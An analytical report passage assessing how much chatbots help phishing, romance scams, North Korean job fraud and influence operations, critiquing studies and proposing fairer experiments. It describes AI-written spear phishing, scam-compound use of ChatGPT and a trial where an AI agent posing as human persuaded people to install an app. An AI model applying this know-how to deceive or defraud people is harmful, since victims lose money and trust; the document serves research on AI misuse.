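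The 2023 test has the same problem. All four emails offered a Starbucks gift card. The experts cleaned up the language, but they also added a logo, the recipient's name and the name of the university. GPT-4's email was surely fluent too, but it did not name the university and got far fewer clicks than the experts' email, so fluency can hardly explain the gap between them.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) also reported the later results in a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, where they wrote that the AI emails performed 350% better than the control group. The arithmetic is right, but the human experts' emails beat the control group by the same margin. The groups were also small (the experts caught 13 of 24 people), so the true difference between AI and the experts could be nearly 30 percentage points either way.

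Participants' explanations suggest that personal detail made the emails more convincing. About 40% of those in the AI groups who explained their reaction said that personalisation made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Participants found the presentation, which includes spelling and grammar, equally trustworthy in the AI and expert emails. They had volunteered for a study and expected marketing emails, which may be why they clicked so much more often than the German university's staff.

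### The same brief for a professional and GPT-4

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared AI and human writing more fairly, at a large American university. They gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same three briefs, then adjusted the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and personal detail, while keeping the professional's writing style. The emails went to 9,129 employees and appeared to come from inside the university.

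| Subject | Human writer | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| A job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

An email's topic affected how often people clicked far more than who wrote it. Whether the professional or GPT-4 wrote the emails, people clicked on the supervisor's request more than four times as often as on the job offer. The paper marks the overall difference between the writers as significant, but it is just short of significance by the usual two-sided test (p ≈ 0.07). The difference also comes entirely from the eclipse emails. Without them, 13.1% of people clicked on the professional's emails and 13.0% on GPT-4's.

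Chance differences between recipients are unlikely to explain the eclipse result. But the study tested only two emails on about 3,000 people, and GPT-4 may have happened to write a better subject line, since 40% of recipients opened its email and 36% opened the professional's. Another pair of eclipse emails might give the opposite result. To find out, the researchers would need to test more emails, because sending the same pair to more people wouldn't settle the matter.

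Bethany and colleagues chose a communications professional to represent the upper end of human ability. A fraudster who writes badly can therefore get roughly professional writing from GPT-4, but we can't tell from their study how many more people he would catch with it.

Other comparisons are broadly consistent with this one. In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written emails on employees of real organisations. Czybik and colleagues count 36,699 participants in the study and report that more than 30% of people clicked in some cases, particularly in smaller companies. They add that the AI emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing. Bethany and colleagues summarise an older test in which GPT-3's emails deceived fewer people than human-written ones.

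These models are all old now, and newer ones may be better at choosing a story or an argument, so the results on persuasion could soon be out of date. The results on fluency should last longer, because GPT-4 already wrote correct English and newer models have few mistakes left to remove.

### Separating fluency from personal detail

Czybik and colleagues report that AI spear phishing got almost three times the click rate of generic phishing, but the two groups contained different kinds of people. The software could tailor emails only to staff with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. Staff with public information clicked more often even on generic emails.

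Fortunately, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Email to staff with public information | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human writer | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, AI | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Spear phishing, AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |

The two generic emails together caught 5.9%, so AI spear phishing was about 1.8 times as effective, a difference well beyond chance. Comparing the two kinds of AI email best separates fluency from personalisation, since AI wrote both. That ratio is only 1.5, and the difference narrowly misses statistical significance because the generic group was small. Some of the tailored emails' advantage may also come from their subject matter, which was mostly topics like conferences and collaborations.

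The human spear phishing results are further evidence that fluency isn't the main factor. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote these emails from the same kind of public information and caught 24% of recipients, compared with the AI's 10.4%. With only 99 emails, the true rate for the human-written emails could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's rate. The AI system used small open-weight models, and a stronger model might close much of the gap.

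More public information about a target didn't always help the AI, whose emails caught 12.7% of the people with the least and only 6.3% of those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that with longer profiles, the models paraphrased more and relied less on concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be warier, though the generic results show no clear sign of this.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) studied personal detail more directly. The researchers had GPT-4o write every email, so the standard of English stayed roughly the same, and varied how much information they gave it about the recipient. At the lowest level, they gave it only the workplace. The next level added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the highest added a coworker and a shared project. 180 American workers gave 1,436 usable ratings.

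The odds of people saying they would click rose by 28% with each level. Over three steps, that multiplies the odds by 1.28³, or about 2.1. If 10% said they would click at the lowest level, about 19% would say so at the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, so a model that guesses at details could do worse than one that uses only the information it has. The participants knew all the emails were fake, and the study recorded what they said they would do.

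Older tools can add some of this detail. Word processors have long been able to insert names and job titles from a spreadsheet by mail merge, which is roughly the second level. The expert email in the 101-person experiment was in effect a mail merge, with only the recipient's name changed, and it caught as large a share of people as the AI's individually tailored emails. Czybik and colleagues had no group that received such an email, so part of the gain they found from AI spear phishing might have been possible without AI.

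If a fraudster has already researched the recipient and asks a chatbot only to correct his English, the gain from the personal details comes from his research, so an evaluator would not credit it to the chatbot. A model that finds the details and writes a message around them contributes much more, but it is no longer just polishing.

### What personal emails cost

The German researchers spent about $120 to produce 4,010 tailored emails, or about 3 cents each. Their human author took nearly 12 hours to write 100, or about seven minutes each. Heiding and colleagues use hourly wages of $34.55 for the United States and $2.25 for the world as a whole in their calculations. Each human-written email would cost about $4 at the US wage and about 26 cents at the world wage.

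After dividing by the click rates, each click costs 29 cents with AI and either $16.60 or $1.08 with the human author, depending on the wage. AI is cheaper even at the lower wage, and someone paid that wage might not write as well as a senior researcher. An attacker with only 100 targets might still prefer the human, who would catch about 24 of them, compared with ten for AI.

AI spear phishing also has to earn back its extra cost over generic phishing, which costs almost nothing to write. For staff whose information was public, it raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4% at an extra 3 cents per email, or about 66 cents per additional click. Heiding and colleagues value a successful scam at $136 and assume that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to one, so a click is worth between 82 cents and $10.74. Personalisation therefore pays for itself even at the lowest assumed success rate, but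 only narrowly. The assumed rates come from legitimate online marketing, where customers have less reason to change their minds after clicking.

Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. With the lower wage and a middling success rate, they put the hourly profit at $98 for AI and $1.20 for human experts. But they count 30 minutes of the experts' time for every recipient, although a single email served the whole group of 24. If those 30 minutes are spread over the group, the experts make about $80 an hour.

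The researchers fairly point out that one email wouldn't suit a large, varied audience, so an attacker would have to keep writing new ones. How much time AI saves therefore depends on how many different texts an operation needs. It also depends on how thorough the human is. When two of the researchers tried to match the AI's level of detail by hand, they needed about 34 minutes per target, nearly five times as long as the author in Germany.

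The number of texts matters for plain polishing too, because a generic message needs correcting only once. If a fraudster can find a willing native speaker to spend half an hour on it at the American wage, he pays about $17, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of 10,000 recipients. Correcting a mass email was therefore already cheap before chatbots. A chatbot saves much more when every message is different, and still more in the conversation that follows a reply.

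### Spelling mistakes, readers and filters

A July 2025 study by Columbia University researchers, cited by the internet company Cloudflare, found that AI now generates over 51% of spam and that attackers use it mainly to reduce typos and grammatical errors. This shows what attackers want from AI, but they may polish their emails because it's free rather than because it brings in more victims.

Bethany and colleagues questioned 34 people who had entered their details after clicking a link in a phishing email, and several said they had looked for typos or strange symbols. Respondents agreed much more strongly that the internal address had led them to trust the email (4.77 out of 5). Relevance also scored highly, at 4.35. Since everyone who answered had fallen for the email, the questionnaire can't show how many people a typo would have put off.

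An accident in the 101-person experiment hints that visible flaws don't always matter. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link was meant to cover a few words but extended through the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as planned. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a larger link is easier to notice. Heiding and colleagues suggest that a mistake might even make an email seem more human, and they call for systematic tests. However, an oversized link is a different kind of flaw from bad grammar, and only one person mentioned it.

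Wording could also affect whether an email reaches its target. While preparing the same experiment, the researchers found that email services blocked several real scam messages because of their text, but none of the AI-written ones. The filters may have recognised familiar scam phrases rather than poor English. In Germany, the researchers ran 3,949 test emails through the university's filter, which flagged only one.

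In the German test, the filter rarely flagged the text, whether a human or an AI had written it. But the links were harmless, so the test doesn't show how the filter would have treated a real attack. It therefore doesn't refute Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors, whose argument relies on filters to spot malicious links and attachments.

### A five-group experiment

Neither the German nor the American university study sent the same message with and without language mistakes. An experiment that did so could take a message from a non-native writer and send it in five versions:

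| Version | How it is made |
|---|---|
| Raw | The writer's own English |
| Grammar-checked | The raw text after corrections from a checker of 2022 |
| Machine-translated | The writer's message in his own language, put through a translator of 2022 |
| AI-polished | The raw text after a current chatbot has corrected and restyled it |
| Native | A native speaker's version of the same message |

The difference between the AI-polished and raw versions would measure the chatbot's uplift over no tool. Comparing the AI-polished version with the grammar-checked and machine-translated ones would measure its uplift over the tools fraudsters had before ChatGPT. The native version would show roughly how much good language can achieve.

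Suppose 3% of people clicked on the raw version, 4% on both the grammar-checked and the machine-translated versions, 4.5% on the AI-polished one and 5% on the one written by a native speaker. The chatbot would add 1.5 percentage points to the click rate compared with no tool, but only half a point compared with the older tools.

Every version would need to have the same sender, offer, link and facts about the recipient. This is hard to ensure because a chatbot that restyles a message may also add urgency or invent a detail. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study should compare the versions and reject any that make new claims. Each version should also get the same amount of working time.

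The eclipse emails showed that one message wouldn't be enough. The researchers could recruit 20 writers with different levels of English and prepare all five versions of each writer's message, so that a good or bad story would affect every version equally. The apparent senders should also vary, because clumsy English might make a message from a bank unconvincing but seem normal in one from a foreign conference organiser.

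The sample has to be large because click rates are low. For two groups with click rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of people in each group.

| Click rates to tell apart | People per group | People in five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 4% and 6% | 1,900 | 9,300 |
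| 4% and 5% | 6,700 | 33,700 |
| 4% and 4.4% | 39,500 | 197,000 |

The generic groups in the German study were large enough to detect a rise of about half, but not a much smaller one. In the five-group experiment, the researchers should choose one main comparison in advance, such as AI-polished against grammar-checked. If they gave all ten pairs equal weight and corrected for the added risk of false positives, they would need about 11,400 people per group to tell 4% from 5%.

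Testing the raw and native versions first could save a lot of effort. If 13,500 recipients clicked on the two at almost the same rate, language tools would have little to improve, and the choice between a 2022 baseline and today's would hardly matter for this kind of email. If the native version did much better, the other three groups would be worth testing.

Clicks alone would be a poor measure of harm. At the American university, only 44% of the people who clicked then entered their details, so the experiment should record that step too. It should also count how many people report each version, because one early report can let a security team warn everyone else. The researchers should separately run each version through ordinary spam filters, because better wording might help an email get past them.

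An experiment with 33,700 people is feasible, since Weinz and colleagues reached slightly more than that. English would be the easiest language to start with, but the gap between older translators and chatbots is much wider in languages such as Icelandic and Estonian. In Iceland, the full experiment would have to reach about one person in twelve, so Estonia would be more practical.

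## Whether language kept fraudsters out of foreign markets

A fraudster who sends one email to 10,000 people can pay a native speaker to correct it once. That doesn't work for a romance scam, where he has to answer whatever the target says, in her language, for weeks. If poor language skills kept fraudsters out of any foreign market, the effect was probably strongest for scams that depend on long conversations.

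### Two scams run from Cambodia

OpenAI calls the gang of fake lawyers "False Witness". The gang invented at least six law firms, promoted them through social media posts and online ads, and directed people to messaging apps such as Telegram. It also copied the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online fraud. In the chats, the scammers promised to charge nothing until a victim had recovered all their lost money. Then they asked for a 15% "service fee" or a deposit, payable in cryptocurrency.

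An older translation tool would have let the gang read its victims' messages. Replying required better English, because someone who had already lost money to one fraud might well notice odd English from a supposed American attorney. The gang also used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards, as well as confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking outside help. A translation tool couldn't have produced those, so an evaluator shouldn't attribute all of ChatGPT's contribution to language.

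The scammers' messages suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about such "recovery scams" in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion. That averages about $133,000 per complaint, which is high enough that the total may include what some victims lost to the original fraud.

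The second operation, "Date Bait", targeted Indonesian men. It bought social media ads for an invented escort service and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Anyone who clicked met an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent him on to Telegram. Human staff continued the conversation there with help from ChatGPT and some automation. A "mentor" then pressed him to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last, before the gang tried to collect a large final payment that it called the "kill". One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or roughly $1,200. (OpenAI's caption says $12,000, which seems to be a slip.)

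The supervisors spoke Chinese and the workers spoke Indonesian, so the scammers used ChatGPT to translate between them. The gang had solved most of its language problem without AI, by finding staff who spoke the victims' language. An older translator would probably have been good enough for instructions to staff, which don't need to be persuasive. The mentors also used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to victims, where quality mattered more.

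OpenAI thinks the targeted ads were a key reason targets engaged. The gang appeared to be talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, again by its own unverified account. If ads limited how many men the gang could reach, better Indonesian would have added little. The automated receptionist might have added more, because it could greet everyone who clicked.

The baseline for "False Witness" should be an older translator, the obvious alternative to ChatGPT. For "Date Bait", the baseline should also include the Indonesian speakers the gang already had.

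### Inside the scam compounds

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, in which a scammer builds a relationship over weeks and then steers the target into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Most were low-level workers whom the gangs had trafficked, and 30 held more senior roles. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made the first contact and built up trust. Senior specialists then took over to get the money.

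From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to translate, to polish drafts or machine-translated text, and to draft replies from a pasted chat history. Fewer than 35% described newer practices, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once.

The insiders said ChatGPT helped them target people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Gressel and colleagues describe the results as native-level but didn't test them. Online translators had for years covered all of these languages except Cantonese. The gain was probably largest in spoken varieties of Arabic, where the online translator in the 2025 translation competition did badly.

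Some workers put machine-translated text into ChatGPT and asked it to restyle the text, for example to sound like an upper-class professional. They evidently found the translation usable but not good enough. Gangs also had playbooks, and one trafficked worker recalled copying and pasting scripted dialogue. A script needs translating only once, so the uplift from a chatbot should come mostly from the parts of a conversation that no script covers.

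The interviews show what the workers used, but not how much more they stole as a result. Gressel and colleagues found many of their interviewees through charities and survivor networks, and several may have worked in the same compounds. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than automating conversations through a developer's API. But coerced workers who don't know Spanish can't write it however long they are forced to work, so they are a poor substitute for translation.

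### A week of chat with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues also ran a trial of the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was actually an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. On the last day, each partner asked the participants to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the AI (p = 0.007).

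The paper calls the difference in installations significant, but that depends on whether the four people also installed the AI's app. If all four did, an exact test for paired data gives p ≈ 0.03. If even one didn't, p is at least 0.07. Some people may also have simply preferred the AI's app, a productivity tool, to the human's, a puzzle game.

The AI's advantage doesn't seem to come from better English. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages and praised it for listening and being kind. It was available all day and checked in after long silences. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. Real scammers have months of practice and face punishment for missing quotas, so they might do much better than these partners.

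The trial did not include people who write to the target themselves with ChatGPT's help, as the workers in the compounds do. That group would have been the most useful for judging translation and polishing. The trial suggests that a chatbot could replace much of a scammer's work, but it doesn't measure how much a scammer gains when a chatbot corrects his language.

### North Korean remote workers

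North Korea has its IT workers seek remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false names, and their salaries help fund its weapons programmes. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), some of these workers seemed unable to write a professional email in English without Claude. They also needed help with office small talk. In one prompt that Anthropic reconstructed, a worker asks what a colleague means by "we had our first picnic of the season".

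In another reconstructed prompt, a worker asks for a career summary in "simple English words" and without "AI terms". This suggests the workers worried about sounding too polished, and a grammar checker would not have helped with that.

But most of what they asked for was code. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of their activity, other programming 26%, preparing for job interviews 10%, and server-side development 3%. There is no separate category for English, though it was presumably part of the interview practice. Plenty of honest programmers keep their jobs despite imperfect English, but a worker who couldn't code would soon be fired, however good their English was.

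Anthropic argues that the bottleneck used to be training, because North Korea could send out only as many workers as its universities could prepare over several years, and that Claude let less skilled people do the work. The scheme began before language models, as Anthropic (2025) notes in a shorter account of the case, so the need for English and coding skills had not kept North Korea out entirely. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) reports that North Korean workers have used AI since 2024 to increase the scale and sophistication of their operations.

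Anthropic infers from the workers' requests for help that they couldn't cope alone. People also ask for help with things they could do more slowly themselves, so "unable" may be too strong for some of these workers. Even so, an evaluator who classified these accounts as "English correction" would miss most of the uplift.

### Why a scammer might want fewer replies

A more convincing message doesn't always bring in more money. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, tried to explain why 51% of the scam emails on one website mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. By then, many people associated Nigeria with this kind of scam.

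Herley answers that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to hours of correspondence. People who write back and then realise it's a scam waste the scammer's time. An absurd story puts them off at the start, so those who do reply are more likely to pay.

In Herley's model, d is the share of people who will pay, G is the net gain from each of them, and C is the cost of pursuing someone who won't. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

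d > C / (G + C)

Suppose each victim pays $1,000. An absurd story gets 100 replies and five payments, while a believable one gets 1,000 replies and ten payments. The scammer's profit depends on what each conversation costs:

| Cost per conversation | Profit with the absurd story | Profit with the believable story |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $3,000 | −$10,000 |
| $1 | $4,900 | $9,000 |
| Nothing | $5,000 | $10,000 |

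At $20 per conversation, the threshold is 2%. The absurd story exceeds it at 5%, but the believable one falls short at 1%. If a conversation costs less than about $5.60, the believable story makes more money than the absurd one.

A chatbot that drafts replies can therefore change which message a scammer wants to send. If it cuts the cost of each conversation from $20 to $1 and the scammer keeps the absurd story, his profit rises by $1,900. If he also switches to the believable story, his profit rises by $6,000 and he has twice as many victims. Switching stories while conversations still cost $20 would have lost him money. An evaluator who tested the first message and the replies separately would miss this combined effect.

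In Herley's paper, the far-fetched story is what filters out sceptics. People often cite the paper as showing that scammers make spelling mistakes on purpose, and Fox News described it as being about an over-the-top email "complete with typos". But Herley credits the scammers with "mastery of a language" that isn't native to most Nigerians. Bad grammar might put off sceptics too, but Herley didn't test that. A scammer could have a chatbot correct every mistake in an absurd story without losing the filter.

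Trafficked workers make follow-up cheap, as chatbots do, which may be why the compounds could use believable characters before they had ChatGPT. *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams*, a paper from 2015, observed that Nigerian scams were already becoming more targeted and believable to more people. Automating follow-up doesn't remove its whole cost as long as a senior specialist handles the last stage, though he deals only with people who reach it.

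### Phishing in Japan

If language protected some countries, fraud there should have risen after chatbots appeared. Japan is the usual example. In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, Ryan Kalember of the security company Proofpoint says phishing in Japanese was rare for many years because hackers couldn't speak the language or match its manners. He argues that ChatGPT removed that barrier.

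The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025) reports that Proofpoint counted 770 million scam emails in May 2025 and analysed the 240 million that contained sender data. Of those, 81.4% targeted Japanese speakers. The headline's percentage is therefore based on less than a third of the scam emails Proofpoint counted, and Proofpoint sees only about a quarter of the world's email.

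The timing also fits badly with ChatGPT as the cause. Proofpoint dates the start of the sharp rise to around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. The largest jump came in 2025, when ChatGPT had already been available for two years. Monthly volume passed 500 million that year, up from between 100 and 200 million before.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the jump is that one group with a good phishing kit and a large mailing list could produce much of it. The Sun (2025) reports Proofpoint's finding that most of the scams aimed at Japan used a Chinese-language crime tool. TechRadar's *Japanese businesses are being bombarded with millions of phishing messages* describes CoGUI, a kit that Proofpoint saw in a growing number of large campaigns from October 2024 and linked to a Chinese-speaking group. The group may have used a chatbot to write its Japanese, but that would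 have saved it little effort on a mass email.

Japanese records go back further. Hiratsuka (2025), in *フィッシングの現状と対策の最新動向* ("The current state of phishing and the latest countermeasures"), traces the surge in reports to about 2018, when criminals began mass mailings. Hiratsuka, who works for the secretariat of Japan's anti-phishing council, also blames the move to online shopping during the pandemic, weak spam filters and slow adoption of checks on who really sent an email, but does not list AI as a cause. The presentation does mention translation software, but because phishers in 2025 hid their links behind Google Translate web addresses to get past filters.

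The number of messages is also a poor guide to the money lost. The council received a record 1,718,036 reports in 2024, according to Adnkronos' *4.2 B. Yen Stolen in Online Fraud in Japan in 1st Half*. Yet illicit transfers from Japanese bank accounts fell slightly, from 8.73 billion yen in 2023, by Hiratsuka's figures, to 8.69 billion in 2024. In 2025, criminals turned to brokerage accounts, where they sold the owners' shares and bought obscure stocks to push up the price. Many brokers then made extra login checks compulsory.

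Reports to the council have since fallen, from 224,693 in September 2025 to 72,370 in June 2026 (emailexpert, *Japan's anti-phishing council ties June surge to hijacked ISP mailboxes*, 2026). Chatbots did not get worse at Japanese in those nine months, so their language ability doesn't explain the fall. The council attributed a sudden surge within June to hijacked email accounts at Japanese internet providers.

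None of this proves Kalember wrong. Chatbots may have helped with carefully tailored business fraud, which would barely show up in a count of mass emails. His example is a request to change a supplier's billing details.

Other vendors' figures are hard to reconcile. Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI-Generated Phishing Attacks Surged by 14X* reports that Hoxhunt, which sells security training, classed between 1% and 4% of phishing attacks as AI-generated for several years, then 56% in December 2025. The Columbia study that Cloudflare cited found that more than half of spam was already AI-generated by July. The two looked at different kinds of email, and AI-detection software may miss human drafts that a chatbot only corrected. The jump from 4% to 56% in one month could also come from a single large campaign.

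### A fairer before-and-after comparison

Japan may be a poor place to look for the effect, because it is large and rich enough for fraudsters to profit even after hiring Japanese speakers. Suppose a gang must pay $10,000 a month for speakers of a country's language and, before that expense, can make $1 a month for every 1,000 inhabitants. Japan would bring in more than $120,000, Finland about $5,600 and Iceland about $400. The gang would enter Japan without AI, but would target Finland or Iceland only if machine translation or a chatbot cut its language costs below those amounts.

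If language was the barrier, fraud should have risen most in countries with small languages, especially where older translators were poor. Icelandic meets both conditions. Korean is more like Japanese in having a large, rich market, which at least some scammers want to reach. Anthropic found a Telegram bot with over 10,000 monthly users that helped with romance scams aimed at the United States, Japan and Korea, and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model".

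A researcher could use the difference-in-differences method from the eBay study. Suppose losses to romance scams per person rose by 80% in Iceland between 2019–2022 and 2024–2026, and by 50% in Ireland, where most people speak English. If losses would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both countries, something specific to Iceland raised its losses by 20% (1.8/1.5 = 1.2). An evaluator who looked only at Iceland would greatly overestimate chatbots' effect.

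Reports in the two countries need to have followed similar trends for several years before 2022. Japan would fail this test, since its reports had been surging since about 2018. The date when the compounds came to rely on language models also matters. Gressel and colleagues say that these models became the compounds' central writing tool in 2024, so a comparison that ended in 2023 might find no effect.

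Two countries are also too few, because a police raid on one gang or a new bank rule in Iceland could produce the whole 20%. With a dozen or more languages, the researcher could check whether fraud rose more where older translation software was worse. Within each country, the researcher could also compare romance scams with a crime that needs no conversation, such as copying bank cards. If both rose equally, language probably wasn't the reason.

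The way victims report fraud also has to stay the same, and it can easily change. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*, from the international anti-phishing group APWG, attributes a 45% fall in recorded spam campaigns in one quarter to email systems that were stopping users from forwarding suspicious messages to the group. In Japan, according to Hiratsuka, the published count for October 2025 went down, but adding back the reports that the council had left out, such as emails already marked as spam, brought it to about 290,000.

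### What reported losses reveal

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the source of many press figures on AI fraud. The FBI received 22,364 complaints with "AI-related information" in 2025. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses reported to IC3.

| Complaints in 2025 | All losses | Losses with the AI label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
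| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email fraud | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |

The label depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. A victim can spot a celebrity's face moving oddly in a fake video, but someone whose scammer wrote every message with ChatGPT would just remember a person who wrote well. AI probably played a part in more than 2% of romance scam losses, since all 34 insiders said they used ChatGPT every day.

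The label also includes harm unrelated to translation or polishing. The FBI's examples include cloned voices and fake celebrity videos as well as text. A victim of a fake "AI trading" scheme might also have mentioned AI, whether or not the fraudsters used any.

The interviews from the compounds are much better evidence of hidden AI use than the FBI's loss figures. The FBI argues that many victims must not realise how far AI was involved, because total investment losses were so much larger than the losses labelled as AI-related. But the gap would be just as large if the other scammers had used no AI at all.

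Total losses don't settle the matter either:

| Year | Reported losses | Rise in dollars | Rise in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | $2.7 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | $3.4 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $4.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $4.3 billion | 26% |

The dollar increases of 2024 and 2025 were the largest in the table, but losses grew faster in percentage terms before ChatGPT. Neither fact shows whether chatbots raised losses, because the total also depends on the price of cryptocurrency, the number of scam compounds, and how many victims complain. The AI label can't be used to measure the trend either, because the FBI didn't record it in 2023 or 2024, according to its tables for people over 60.

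Fraud alone probably doesn't explain the abrupt changes in some complaint categories. Phishing complaints from people over 60 went from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. The eightfold rise in 2024 suggests a change in how people reported phishing or how the FBI sorted complaints.

Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure uplift. Suppose every romance scammer in the FBI's figures used ChatGPT and took 10% more than he would have with an older translator and grammar checker. The chatbot's credit would be

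$929 million − $929 million / 1.10 ≈ $84 million

which is more than four times the losses with the AI label. If the gain were only 1%, the credit would be about $9 million, or half the labelled losses. The $19 million would be right only if ChatGPT raised takings by about 2%, and that would be a coincidence.

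## Whether language held back influence operations

Fraud victims can report what they lost, but people persuaded by an influence operation (an attempt to sway opinion by people who hide who they are) usually don't know that it influenced them. Investigators therefore mostly measure how far an operation's material spread. OpenAI rates many of the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator.

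| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no pickup beyond the operation's own accounts |
| 2 | Several platforms without pickup by real communities, or one platform with it |
| 3 | Several platforms, with pickup by real communities |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

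The categories rank operations but don't measure audience size. A column on a small newspaper's website can get a 4 with a few dozen readers, while a post with 150,000 views may get only a 3. Ratings can also be wrong. In October 2024, OpenAI rated the Russian operation "Stop News" a 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with websites in Britain. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

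### Fewer errors but no larger audience

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes five operations that the company had disrupted by May 2024. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian, and an Israeli company ran the fifth. Between them, they used OpenAI's models to write in at least nine languages, translate and proofread texts, and debug code. OpenAI concluded that the operators had produced more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have alone. Yet none of the five rated above a 2 on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which measures impact from 1 to 6, and OpenAI saw no meaningful increase in their audiences as a result of its services.

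One of the Russian groups posted short political comments on Telegram, aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States. OpenAI called it "Bad Grammar" because of its sloppy writing, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. A model's correct English is of limited help to a group that doesn't read what it posts, and this one even posted some of the model's refusals, according to The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says*.

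Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI let propagandists write more and translate better, but didn't help with their main problem, which was getting the text in front of people in a credible way. Distribution was probably the bottleneck for these five operations. Hardly anyone saw their posts, so they provide little evidence about how fluency affects an operation that already has readers.

A Chinese campaign in late 2025 against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, had the same problem. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but the operators apparently went ahead with other tools. Their first hashtag meant "right-wing symbiont", and in November accounts began posting a more idiomatic Japanese version. OpenAI found a YouTube channel that had posted the same video under both hashtags and under an English title. None of the copies had more than four views, so the better Japanese had almost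 no chance to make a difference.

### Six posts from one prompt

The operation that OpenAI calls "Fish Food" comes closer to an experiment. It supplied text to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and to other accounts with no declared link to Rybar. Once, a user had ChatGPT write seven English posts from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account.

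| | Most-viewed post | Least-viewed post |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Account's followers | Over 600,000 | 827 |

The same model wrote all six posts at the same time, yet one got at least 2,600 times as many views as another. AI-written text clearly wasn't enough to attract an audience. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts probably made the difference, and rated the operation at the top end of 3.

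Follower counts explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. If views had been proportional to followers, the small account would have got about 207 views instead of 57. The remaining factor of three to four could come from the wording, the time of posting, X's ranking system or fake views. It is much larger than one might expect from better English, so it could hide even a substantial language effect. OpenAI published figures for only the two extremes, and the six posts had different texts.

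A more basic problem is that all six posts were presumably about equally fluent, so comparing them can't show whether fluency matters. The large account may also have gained some of its followers by writing well for years.

A channel with few followers can still get many views. The "Stop News" TikTok channel, which had an AI newsreader, had only about 1,900 followers, but OpenAI found that its most popular video had 63,300 views and its least popular had 87. TikTok recommends videos to people who don't follow the channel, so content may matter more there than on X. The topic or the pictures could explain the difference in views just as well as the language could.

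A fairer experiment would have the same accounts post clumsy and polished versions of the same messages, with the version chosen at random each time. No record of a real operation includes such a comparison.

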